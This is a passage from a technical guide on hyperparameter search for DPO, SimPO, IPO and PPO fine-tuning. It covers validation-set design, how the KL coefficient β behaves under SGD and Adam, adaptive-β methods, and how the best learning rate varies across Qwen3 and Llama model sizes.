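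The second gain is larger partly because the tasks differ, so the extra 0.55 points can't all be credited to the extra 700 questions. A third experiment used 1,024 new validation questions for GSM8K and gained 0.40 points over using 32. The last doubling, from 512 to 1,024, contributed only 0.08 points of that gain.

In the 60 mathematics runs, the checkpoint chosen with 32 examples was on average 0.31 points worse than the final one. With about 310 examples, it was 0.01 points better. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, but they suggest that the larger set mostly prevented the selection of checkpoints worse than the final one. For a DPO search with a noisy judge, 200 prompts are enough to discard failed configurations, and 500 to 1,000 are a reasonable minimum for choosing among the rest.

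### Benchmarks without a validation split

AlpacaEval 2 has no validation split, so a developer who wants to report a score on it needs other data to choose the model. There are three ways to get that data.

The easiest option is to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints on a different benchmark, such as Arena-Hard. This leaves all of AlpacaEval 2 for the final test and keeps the score comparable with published ones. However, the two benchmarks may favour different models. Lambert and colleagues found that their 70-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, with 49.8% against 33.4%, but lost on HREF, another instruction-following benchmark, which they had built, with 42.3% against 45.6%.

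Dividing the benchmark in two guarantees that the validation prompts resemble the test prompts. But with about 400 prompts in each half, the standard error is 1.4 times that of the full set, and comparing the result with another model's published score requires rescoring that model on the same half. The developer can also choose a candidate on each half in turn, test it on the other half, and average the two test scores. This uses every prompt, but the two halves may pick different candidates, so the average describes the selection procedure rather than one model.

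Building a matching prompt set takes the most work, but it leaves the benchmark intact, and the developer can make the set as large as the evaluation budget allows. Chang and colleagues built their 1,024 GSM8K validation questions from records that they could trace to the official training questions. They removed anything that overlapped with the fine-tuning data or the test set, and kept only one question from any group whose questions differed only in their numbers. It is hard to know whether a new set matches. An easy check is to score a few existing models on both sets and compare the rankings, provided none of those models is a candidate.

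A matching set is probably the best choice for a benchmark as small as AlpacaEval 2 if suitable prompts are available. Halving a benchmark with several thousand items is simpler and loses little.

### Dividing a whole suite

Developers of general chat models report many benchmarks and can apply the first approach to all of them. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues divided their benchmarks into a development suite, which guided their decisions, and an unseen suite, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. Every skill except safety had at least one benchmark in each suite. The table shows, in points, how DPO changed the scores of the 8-billion-parameter SFT model.

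| Skill | Development benchmark | Change | Unseen benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.8 | GPQA | −0.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | −2.1 | AGIEval | +5.6 |
| Mathematics | MATH | +10.5 | DeepMind Mathematics | +0.7 |
| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | BigCodeBench | −2.0 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | +8.3 | IFEval-OOD | +6.3 |
| Average | | +3.4 | | +2.0 |

More than half of the average gain carried over, but almost none of the gain in mathematics did. Lambert and colleagues think this is mainly because of formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and their models kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with the reasoning and with the program that extracts the answer.

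Development benchmarks can also shape the training data. IFEval tests 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The Tülu 3 team generated training prompts with the same 25 types of constraint. Removing all the synthetic data of this kind, which also included mathematics and coding prompts, lowered the SFT model's IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. The same removal changed the score on IFEval-OOD, which has 52 new constraints, from 17.6 to 18.0. The data's 19-point benefit on the development benchmark therefore did not appear on the unseen one.

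*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the same institute, also kept a set of held-out tasks and urged developers to declare which tasks they monitor during development. For its successor, Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues followed this only in part. They held out four benchmarks for the base model. For the later stages, they swept the learning rate for fine-tuning, and the learning rate and dataset size for DPO, and picked the best checkpoints using their evaluation suite and informal questions to the models. The main results come from the same suite, so by the usual definition they are validation scores. The suite now includes GPQA and AGIEval, which were unseen benchmarks for Tülu 3.

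The resulting bias is probably small on the steadier benchmarks. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated evaluations of the same model, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.2 points for MMLU, but 1.2 for AlpacaEval and 1.5 for GPQA. These figures do not include the error from having a limited set of questions, which repeating the evaluation does not reveal.

Consulting the test set matters more when it has fewer questions and the results are closer. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose checkpoints by average accuracy on the same four benchmarks they reported, which have 1,101 questions in all. Their best method scored between 45.1% and 50.0% at four checkpoints, and they reported the 50.0%. They evaluated the standard baseline at only one checkpoint, where it scored 48.4%. The standard error of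 such an average is about 1.4 points, so choosing the best checkpoint could account for a good part of the 1.7-point lead.

Changing the judge between selection and reporting is only a partial remedy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes DPO sweeps over the learning rate and β on a suite that included AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with open models as judges. The final results used GPT judges. Changing judges keeps the open models' peculiarities out of the reported score, but a candidate that suits those prompts keeps its advantage.

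A separate validation split can still lead to the wrong choice if it does not resemble the intended use. A random sample of the training data has the same gaps as the rest. Conversations in the Tülu 3 data average 2.4 turns, and most samples are shorter than 2,048 tokens, so validation prompts drawn from them would be a poor test of how a model handles a long contract or the twentieth message of a conversation. A developer who expects such requests has to collect them separately and report their win rate on its own, since a few dozen long prompts would hardly affect the average across 500 prompts.

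## Setting the KL coefficient

In the objective, β weights the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the usual advice is that a smaller β should let the trained model move further. This is only partly true in DPO, because β also affects the size of each update.

### What a smaller β is meant to do

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and 73% of them prefer the first. The average DPO loss for this pair is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.73, so βΔ is about 1. The best margin Δ is therefore about 10 at β = 0.1 and about 100 at β = 0.01, in line with the usual reading of β.

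Most preference datasets have only one verdict per pair, though. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, so no finite margin minimises it at any β. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that, whatever the β, DPO can produce degenerate models from a finite dataset in which one response always wins. How far training moves the model therefore also depends on when the updates become negligible or training ends.

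Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models at five values of β. Each run lasted three epochs on UltraFeedback, and they chose each run's checkpoint by validation loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
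| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2, two chat models built from these same SFT models, used β = 0.1, but Liu and colleagues got their best results at 0.01 and 0.02. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly one point, so we can't tell from the table whether 0.01 or 0.02 is better for the Mistral model, and even the gains over 0.1 are uncertain. The Tulu model's failure at 0.005 is much clearer. It came only two steps below that model's best value, so someone needs to read a few of the outputs when a search includes small values of β.

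Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also found in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that a KL coefficient of 0.01 suited a Mistral 7B model. Their DPO runs at other values did much worse on MT-Bench, and some scored below the SFT model. They warn that 0.01 is not a universal solution.

Liu and colleagues' measurements also help explain why a large β can limit a model's improvement. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of validation pairs. After DPO, that share was 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. The share of pairs with a positive Δ changed much less, from 72% at β = 0.1 to 77% at 0.005. At a large β, a modest positive margin is enough to lower the loss, but often not enough to reverse the SFT model's preference for the rejected response.

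The model trained with a β of 0.005 ranked existing responses best but had the lowest win rate of the five. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β leaves more tokens with very large changes in probability. They suggest that these changes make the model unstable when it generates text.

### How β scales the update

The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). In the DPO loss u is βΔ, so the chain rule adds a factor of β:

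∂L/∂Δ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means the loss falls as the margin grows. The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at one half when Δ is zero and shrinks as the margin grows. It reaches 0.1 when βΔ is about 2.2, which is a margin of 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. A pair therefore continues to change the model for longer when β is small, as the usual reading predicts.

The β in front has the opposite effect. At the start of training, the gradient is −0.05 at β = 0.1 and −0.005 at β = 0.01. With plain gradient descent (SGD), dividing β by ten therefore has the same effect on the first step as dividing the learning rate by ten.

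Kruzhilov checked this on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01. At the first logged step, the size of the gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2%.

To separate the two effects, we can compare runs in which β times the learning rate is the same, so that their first updates match. Kruzhilov did this with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. After six epochs, the KL divergence was 0.72 per token at β = 0.01, but only 0.12 at β = 0.03 with a third of the learning rate. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further when the initial updates are the same size. The two validation losses were nearly equal because the loss depends only on the product βΔ, so losses at different β are not comparable.

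Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β. The minimum stays in the same place, but the gradient becomes −σ(−βΔ), so β no longer scales the first update. Under SGD, this is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by β, and tuning the learning rate separately for each β gives much the same benefit. In eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates, Kruzhilov detected no significant difference between the two versions of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval.

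### How Adam partly hides the effect

Most developers train language models with Adam, or its variant AdamW, instead of SGD. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients are all ten times smaller still gets about the same update.

We can write a parameter's DPO gradient as βh, where h is everything apart from the β in front. With m the running average of h, v that of h², and η the learning rate, Adam's update is

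−η · m / ( √v + eps/β )

Here eps is a small constant that prevents division by zero (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). The β in front cancels as long as eps/β is much smaller than √v.

Kruzhilov estimated from training logs how small β must be for the cancellation to fail. At the start of a run with Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the updates fall to half their normal size at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. For Mamba-2, which has a different architecture and was trained on different data, this happens at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Developers normally use values between 0.01 and 0.2, far above both estimates. In runs with AdamW, Qwen3-4B barely changed at β = 10⁻⁶ but learned clearly at 0.001.

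The threshold is proportional to eps, which some training code sets much higher than the default. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used an eps of 10⁻⁵. Using that value in the Qwen3-4B DPO run would raise the threshold to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the first updates would already be about 10% smaller at a β of 0.006.

Adam can cancel only a factor that all the gradients share, and σ(−βΔ) varies from pair to pair, so β still determines which pairs influence the update most. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin Δ of −20, which the model has moved the wrong way, has about 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of +20. At β = 0.01 the ratio is only 1.2, so training keeps increasing margins that are already large.

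For an ordinary DPO run with AdamW, a smaller β generally means the trained model moves further from the reference model. A first search could try β at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each with several learning rates.

### Where training stops under plain gradient descent

With SGD, nothing cancels the factor β in front of the gradient, and the two effects oppose each other. Kruzhilov models the outcome by assuming that a pair stops affecting training once the size of its gradient falls below a tolerance τ. This tolerance represents everything that ends progress in practice, including noise in the updates, the falling learning rate and the limited number of steps.

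Training on a pair stops when β · σ(−βΔ) = τ. Since σ(−u) = 1/(1 + e^u), this gives e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and the margin at which training stops is

Δ* = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

The formula applies only when β is greater than 2τ. Below that, the initial gradient, β/2, is already under the tolerance, so the model never changes.

With τ = 0.0006, a β of 0.001 falls in this dead zone because its initial gradient is only 0.0005. At β = 0.002, β/τ − 1 is 2.33, its logarithm is 0.847, and dividing by 0.002 gives a margin of about 424. The margin is about 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. It is largest at a β of about 4.6τ, or 0.0028. The predicted movement therefore rises from zero to its maximum as β increases from 0.001 to about 0.0028, then declines slowly at higher values.

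Kruzhilov compared this prediction with a sweep of 14 values of β on Qwen3-4B. The runs used SGD with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The table shows half of the sweep, with predictions calculated at τ = 0.0006.

| β | Predicted Δ* | Measured average Δ | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
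| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The measured KL divergence rises and then falls, as the model predicts for the margin, and it is higher at β = 0.002 than at 0.01. If β simply controlled how far the policy moves, the smallest β would have given the largest divergence.

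The model fits the details less well. The run at β = 0.001, in the dead zone, still reached a KL divergence of 0.35 per token. The measured margins are only a quarter to a half of the predicted ones, though Kruzhilov treats the prediction as an upper limit for one idealised pair, which an average over real pairs should not reach. The evidence for the model is the overall shape of the curve. The location of the peak does not test the model, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep.

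A small KL divergence under SGD can therefore have either of two causes. Qwen3-4B stayed close to the reference model at both β = 0.0005 and β = 0.075, with divergences of 0.04 and 0.07 per token. The updates were too weak at the lower β, while the gradients faded after a modest change at the higher one. Telling these causes apart takes a second run at a different β or learning rate.

In the stopping model, the best β also depends on the learning rate. A higher learning rate produces a larger update from the same gradient, which lowers τ and moves the peak to a smaller β. The best β from a sweep at one learning rate may be a poor choice at another, so a developer should search over the two together.

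### The same symbol in other losses

Several other methods have a setting called β, but a value that works in one can be useless in another. In the table, a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token that the trained model gives to the chosen and rejected responses. The margin Δ̄ is (a_w − a_l) minus the same difference for the reference model.

| Method | Loss for one pair | What β sets | Values in use |
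|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | How quickly the gradient fades as the total margin grows | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | −log σ(βΔ̄) | The same, for the margin per token | 5 in Tülu 3 |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | The target margin, 1/(2β) | 0.01 to 1 |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(a_w − a_l) − γ) | The scale of a per-token difference, with no reference model | 2 to 10 |

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response. If both responses have 200 tokens, β has to be 200 times as large to give the same loss as ordinary DPO. At that length, the β of 5 that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3 corresponds to 0.025 in ordinary DPO, which is close to the best values that Liu and colleagues found. A developer who carries over the usual 0.1 from ordinary DPO gets the equivalent of 0.0005.

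IPO, or identity preference optimisation, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Its target margin is finite even for a pair with one verdict, at 5 when β = 0.1 and 50 when β = 0.01. A smaller β still requires more movement, but the gradient at the start is −1/β, so under SGD a tenfold cut in β makes the first update ten times larger, whereas in DPO it makes the first update smaller. Meng and colleagues tried β values from 0.01 to 1 for IPO when they compared SimPO with other methods.

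The losses differ widely on the example from the first section, where the trained model gave the chosen summary a log-probability of −41 and the rejected one −44, and Δ was 5. Suppose both summaries have 40 tokens. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.47. The length-normalised loss is 0.69, almost the same as before training, because Δ̄ is only 0.125. The IPO loss is zero because Δ equals its target of 5, and a larger Δ would raise the loss. The SimPO loss with β = 2 and γ = 1 is 1.21, because the log-probability difference per token is 0.075, well below the target margin of 0.5.

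SimPO's loss contains no reference model, so its β does not control how closely the trained model stays to one. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ξ-DPO* that the constant γ replaces the reference model's own preference between the two responses, which length-normalised DPO calculates for each pair. SimPO's target margin is γ/β per token, so changing β also changes the effect of γ.

This matters for interpreting an experiment by Fan and colleagues, who trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SimPO. On pairs whose responses were close in quality, using β = 2, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with a large difference in quality, using β = 10, the same change lowered it only from 31.5% to 30.2%. They conclude that the effect of γ depends on the data. However, β also differed, so the required margin per token fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first case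 and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. A margin of 3 means that the tokens of the chosen response must be about 20 times as likely, on average, as those of the rejected one. This requirement may explain the very low win rate even if the difference between the datasets had no effect.

### The penalty in reinforcement learning

PPO's β scales only the KL penalty, so a larger β should hold the model closer to the reference. The right value depends on the scale of the reward. If a new reward model gives scores twice as large, β has to double to keep the same trade-off. However, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that its PPO runs were fairly robust to differences in scale between reward models, even without normalising the rewards.

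Even in theory, the value of the KL coefficient carries over to DPO only if the reward has the right scale. DPO's derivation uses a Bradley–Terry model in which the noise in people's judgements has a scale of 1. If the scale is s instead, people prefer the chosen response with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/s), where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Kruzhilov shows that an objective with KL coefficient λ then leads to a DPO loss with β = λ/s. DPO's β therefore combines the strength of the KL penalty with the noise in the labels, and the preference data alone are not enough to separate them.

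How small β can be in PPO depends mainly on how reliable the reward model is. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter language model against two reward models at several values of β. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, average benchmark performance fell sharply as β shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, performance fell much less and was highest at a smaller β. This fits earlier findings that quality rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, and that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

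The best β also depends on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the smallest β, but GSM8K scores fell considerably. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so optimising harder against the reward brought responses closer to what GPT-4 prefers. Choosing β by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have made the model worse at mathematics.

The original PPO algorithm could adjust the penalty during training, raising β when the divergence was above a target and lowering β when the divergence was below it. The developer then chooses the target instead of β. Ivison and colleagues used a fixed coefficient and noted that most recent implementations had also dropped the adaptive version.

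Some later reinforcement learning omits the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it for Olmo 3 in 2025 to allow larger changes to the model, and reported no over-optimisation or instability as a result. Much of the reward in that stage came from programs that check mathematical answers or run code. Such a reward doesn't lose accuracy as the model moves away from its starting point, which weakens one of the main reasons for the penalty. The result is therefore not good evidence for dropping the penalty when the reward is a small model fitted to human preferences.

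### Methods that adapt or remove β

Researchers have tried to avoid searching for β either by adjusting it during training or by designing a loss without it. The argument for adjusting β is that the best value depends on the data, so a single value is a compromise for a mixed dataset. *β-DPO* (2024) compared pairs whose responses were close in quality with pairs that differed widely. According to the figures that Fan and colleagues reproduce, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on the close pairs but increased it from 7% to 31% on the others.

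*β-DPO* sets β for each batch by comparing the batch's average margin with a running average. In four experiments with different data mixtures, this raised scores from a range of 29–51 with a fixed β to a range of 35–58. Setting β separately for each pair lowered the score from 50.2 to 49.2 in one mixture and from 29.2 to 16.8 in another, because unusual pairs received extreme values of β.

The method still needs a starting β. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that its adjustments depend strongly on the micro-batch size, the number of pairs processed at once. Developers usually choose that number to fit the available memory, so moving the same run to different hardware could change the result.

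Lee and colleagues adjust β for each pair in a method they call ε-DPO. At every step, they estimate how the model would score the pair if its β were slightly lower or slightly higher. They get the estimate by combining the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, of the trained and reference models. For the lower β the logits are

(1 + ε) · f − ε · f_ref

where f and f_ref are the two models' logits and ε is a small number. This exaggerates what training has changed so far. For the higher β, the signs in front of ε are reversed, which moves the scores back towards the reference model. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the estimate needs no further passes through either model.

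ε-DPO uses β/(1 + ε) for a pair if the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows steadily from the higher β to the lower. If the lead shrinks steadily, it uses β/(1 − ε), and otherwise it leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. Lee and colleagues report better results than fixed-β DPO and *β-DPO*, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that setting β per pair does harm. ε-DPO probably avoids this harm because it allows only a small change per step, so an unusual pair can't receive an extreme value.

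The small changes accumulate, however. With ε = 0.01, β would end up more than 100 times smaller if every pair called for a lower β throughout a run of 469 steps. ε therefore sets how fast β can drift, and the developer must choose two numbers instead of one. The estimate also treats the current model as the optimum for the current β, which is a poor approximation early in training. At the first step the two models are identical, so the method cannot detect any effect of β.

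Liao and colleagues adapt γ to each pair in a SimPO-style loss, using a smaller margin when the chosen response depends much more on the prompt than the rejected one. This makes the choice of any single γ less important, but the developer still has to set β and the minimum and maximum of γ.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove β, γ and the reference model together. Their loss for one pair is

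−exp(a_w) + exp(a_l)

Here exp(a) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Training raises it for the chosen response and lowers it for the rejected one. The paper reports gains of up to 5.7 points over earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2.

SimPER's loss has a fixed scale. Its gradient with respect to the average log-probability a is proportional to exp(a), which is 0.37 when a is −1 and 0.05 when a is −3. The gradient on a rejected response therefore shrinks as that response becomes less likely, much as the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows. A developer can use β to change how soon this happens in DPO, but SimPER uses the same scale for every dataset. Fan and colleagues call SimPER's performance unsatisfactory, and Liao and colleagues argue that methods of this type may do worse on inconsistent data. Both groups were proposing competing methods, so a developer would do better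 to run SimPER once as a baseline than to rely on either verdict.

ξ-DPO, the method of Fan and colleagues, replaces SimPO's β and γ with one target, ξ. It divides the difference a_w − a_l by the size of the sum a_w + a_l. Any β multiplying both terms would cancel, and the ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared distance between this ratio and ξ, with almost no gradient for pairs that already exceed the target. That exception is essential. Without it, training pulls the best-separated pairs back towards ξ, and the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

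They calculate the ratio for every training pair before training starts and set ξ to a high percentile of those values. They use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model built the dataset, since a strong model can identify pairs that are close in quality, and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. The results change little within the ranges they tested. The Llama 3 model's win rate ranged from 56.4% to 57.5% between the 90th and 95th percentiles. For a Mistral model on data from the weaker reward model, it ranged from 32.4% to 33.2% between the 97th and 99.9th.

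The developer still has to decide which kind of dataset they have, and these tests don't show how much a wrong decision would hurt performance, because neither dataset was tried with the other's percentiles. In both cases, the highest percentile tested gave the best result on the benchmark that Fan and colleagues used for their main comparison.

The percentile rule can also produce a target that training will hardly ever reach. For one dataset, it set ξ to 0.9, a target that a pair meets only when the rejected response's average log-probability is 19 times the chosen one's in magnitude. Training then keeps pushing nearly all pairs toward the target until it ends, and how far the model moves depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

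The same is true to some degree of every method without a reference model, since its loss does not penalise moving away from the SFT model. Removing β leaves one fewer hyperparameter to tune, but it makes choosing the learning rate carefully more important.

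## Setting the learning rate

The learning rate for preference optimisation is usually well below the rate for the preceding supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the gap varies a lot. For the first OLMo model, *OLMo* (2024) gives an SFT rate only four times the DPO rate. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used SFT rates at least 80 times the DPO rate.

| Model | SFT rate | DPO rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
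| OLMo | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction model | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 80 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning model | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 625 |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning model | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ (two runs, averaged) | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | over 700 |

### Why the rate has to be low

With Adam, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however much the model has left to learn. The sum of the scheduled rates over a run is therefore a rough limit on how far a parameter can move. In the experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, SFT took about 30,400 steps with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, for a limit of about 0.46. A DPO run of 2,031 steps with a peak of 10⁻⁶ has a limit of about 0.001. DPO needs much less movement because it adjusts an assistant that already works, whereas SFT has to turn a text predictor into one.

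The DPO loss also makes large updates riskier. SFT raises the log-probability of a given text, which cannot go above zero, and the gradient fades as the text becomes likely. DPO can lower its loss by reducing the log-probability of the rejected response, which has no lower limit. If the chosen response also becomes less likely, the lost probability goes to other text, and the preference data doesn't show whether that text is any good.

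However, the loss probably explains only part of the gap. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the DPO stage of the Olmo 3 7B instruction model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same SFT model on only the chosen responses from the same data at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the two rates differed by a factor of 5 rather than 80. This is weak evidence because they followed recommended ranges instead of tuning the SFT rate, but it suggests that any late adjustment to a finished assistant needs small updates.

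### Signs of a wrong rate

A learning rate that is far too high usually causes obvious problems in the outputs. Meng and colleagues warn that SimPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can make a model write incoherent sentences or repeat itself. A learning rate that is only somewhat too high may leave the text fluent but lower the win rate or mathematics benchmark score, so the developer needs to compare the model with the SFT model it started from.

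A jumpy loss and a steep fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses are warning signs that the learning rate of a DPO run is too high. Some fall is normal, so comparing the run with one at a lower rate is more informative than using any fixed threshold.

If the learning rate is too low, the model's responses are almost the same as the SFT model's, its win rate against that model stays near 50%, and the margin Δ hardly grows. The loss also stays near its starting value of 0.69, but this alone is weak evidence of a low learning rate when β is small, because βΔ is then small too. Training software often logs βΔ as the "reward margin", and developers can divide it by β to compare Δ across runs.

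PPO logs also include the KL divergence and the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compares PPO runs at a higher and a lower learning rate. Entropy fell faster at the higher rate, so the model stopped exploring alternatives earlier. Accuracy also rose sooner, so a short PPO run can make a high rate look better than it is. But accuracy fluctuated more than at the lower rate, and the paper links this instability to earlier reports of sudden jumps in the KL divergence.

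### A grid over five model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues studied how the best settings change with model size, using five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on the same instruction data, then ran DPO for one epoch on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data for the Olmo 3 instruction models.

Mahadik and colleagues ran the same nine configurations on every model, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the grid for each model size towards the rates that looked promising, bringing the total to between 10 and 18 configurations per model. They also ran the nine shared configurations on three Llama models, and on UltraFeedback for all five Qwen3 models.

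They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four were chat benchmarks that need a judge (Elo ratings, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2). The other seven need no judge and cover science questions (ARC-Challenge and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and PIQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and following exact instructions (IFEval). To combine benchmarks with different scales, they expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average across configurations for that model size, then took the mean.

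Two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately scored the same chat responses. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the judges ranked the nine shared configurations in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, their rankings did not agree (−0.27), so its chat results are a poor basis for choosing a configuration.

### What a poor choice costs

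For the 4-billion-parameter model, 16 DPO configurations were compared, with learning rates from 1 to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.08. The best was about 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. The best configuration was only 176 points above the SFT model, so the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would be expected to win only a third of comparisons with it.

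Noise inflates a range like this, because the best configuration probably had some good luck and the worst some bad luck. Even if 16 configurations are equally good, their scores should span about 3.5 standard deviations of the error. A win rate on 500 prompts has a sampling error of 2.2 percentage points, or about 15 Elo points. Suppose that training seeds and other sources of randomness double this to 30. Noise alone would then produce a range of about 105 points, but when combined with real differences between configurations, it would add only about 20 of the observed 295 points.

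Each configuration had only one training seed, so the true error could be larger than 30 points. It would have to be about 80 points to produce the whole range by chance, which seems unlikely. The data therefore support avoiding the worst settings much more strongly than they support picking any one setting as the best.

### How the best rate changes with model size

The table gives the learning rate of the best configuration at each size, in units of 10⁻⁶. "Overall" weights all eleven benchmarks equally.

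| Model | Rates tried | Best overall | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on benchmarks without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1 to 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 1 to 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4B | 0.4 to 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.4 to 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14B | 0.08 to 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

The best overall learning rate rises from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and then falls at each larger size. Mahadik and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a smooth surface to the chat scores as a function of learning rate and β and located its peak. The initial rise is less certain than the later fall, because the learning rate of the single best chat configuration drops between the two smallest models and the judges disagreed about the smallest model.

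Larger models may need lower learning rates because each unit in a wider network adds up more inputs, so its output can change more when every parameter changes by the same amount. But in the results without a judge, the best rate doesn't decline steadily as models grow, and at 8 and 14 billion parameters it is ten times higher than on the chat benchmarks. The best rate in this table therefore depends on the measure used to choose it.

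Several of the best learning rates were at the edge of the range tested. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the best rate for chat was the lowest one tested, so a lower rate might have done better. The two smallest models were never trained at rates below 10⁻⁶. Because of these gaps, the trend can help in choosing where to search, but not in calculating the best rate for a new model.

On the chat benchmarks, the whole ranking of configurations also changed with model size, and settings that worked relatively well on a small model tended to work relatively badly on a large one. The rankings of the nine shared configurations had a correlation of 0.70 between the two smallest models and 0.48 to 0.82 among the three largest, but every correlation between a small and a large model was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72.

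To measure the cost of reusing a configuration, Mahadik and colleagues calculated its regret, which is

( best score − score of the chosen configuration ) / ( best score − worst score )

Regret is 0 for the best configuration tried and 1 for the worst. On the overall score, the best shared configuration for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.01. At 4 billion parameters, it had a regret of 0.997. The same configuration was also the best for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and its regret at 8 billion parameters was only 0.287. A smooth decline in the best rate wouldn't produce this pattern. The pattern may reflect noise from single runs, or it may arise because higher rates scored better at 8 billion parameters on the benchmarks without a judge.

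Configuration rankings also did not carry over reliably between similarly sized models from different families. On the overall score, the correlation between rankings was 0.67 for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, −0.67 for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are imprecise because they come from nine configurations with one seed each, but they give no reason to expect a learning rate to carry over between families. A short run on the target model is a better guide, as described in the section on running the search.

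### Moving to another preference dataset

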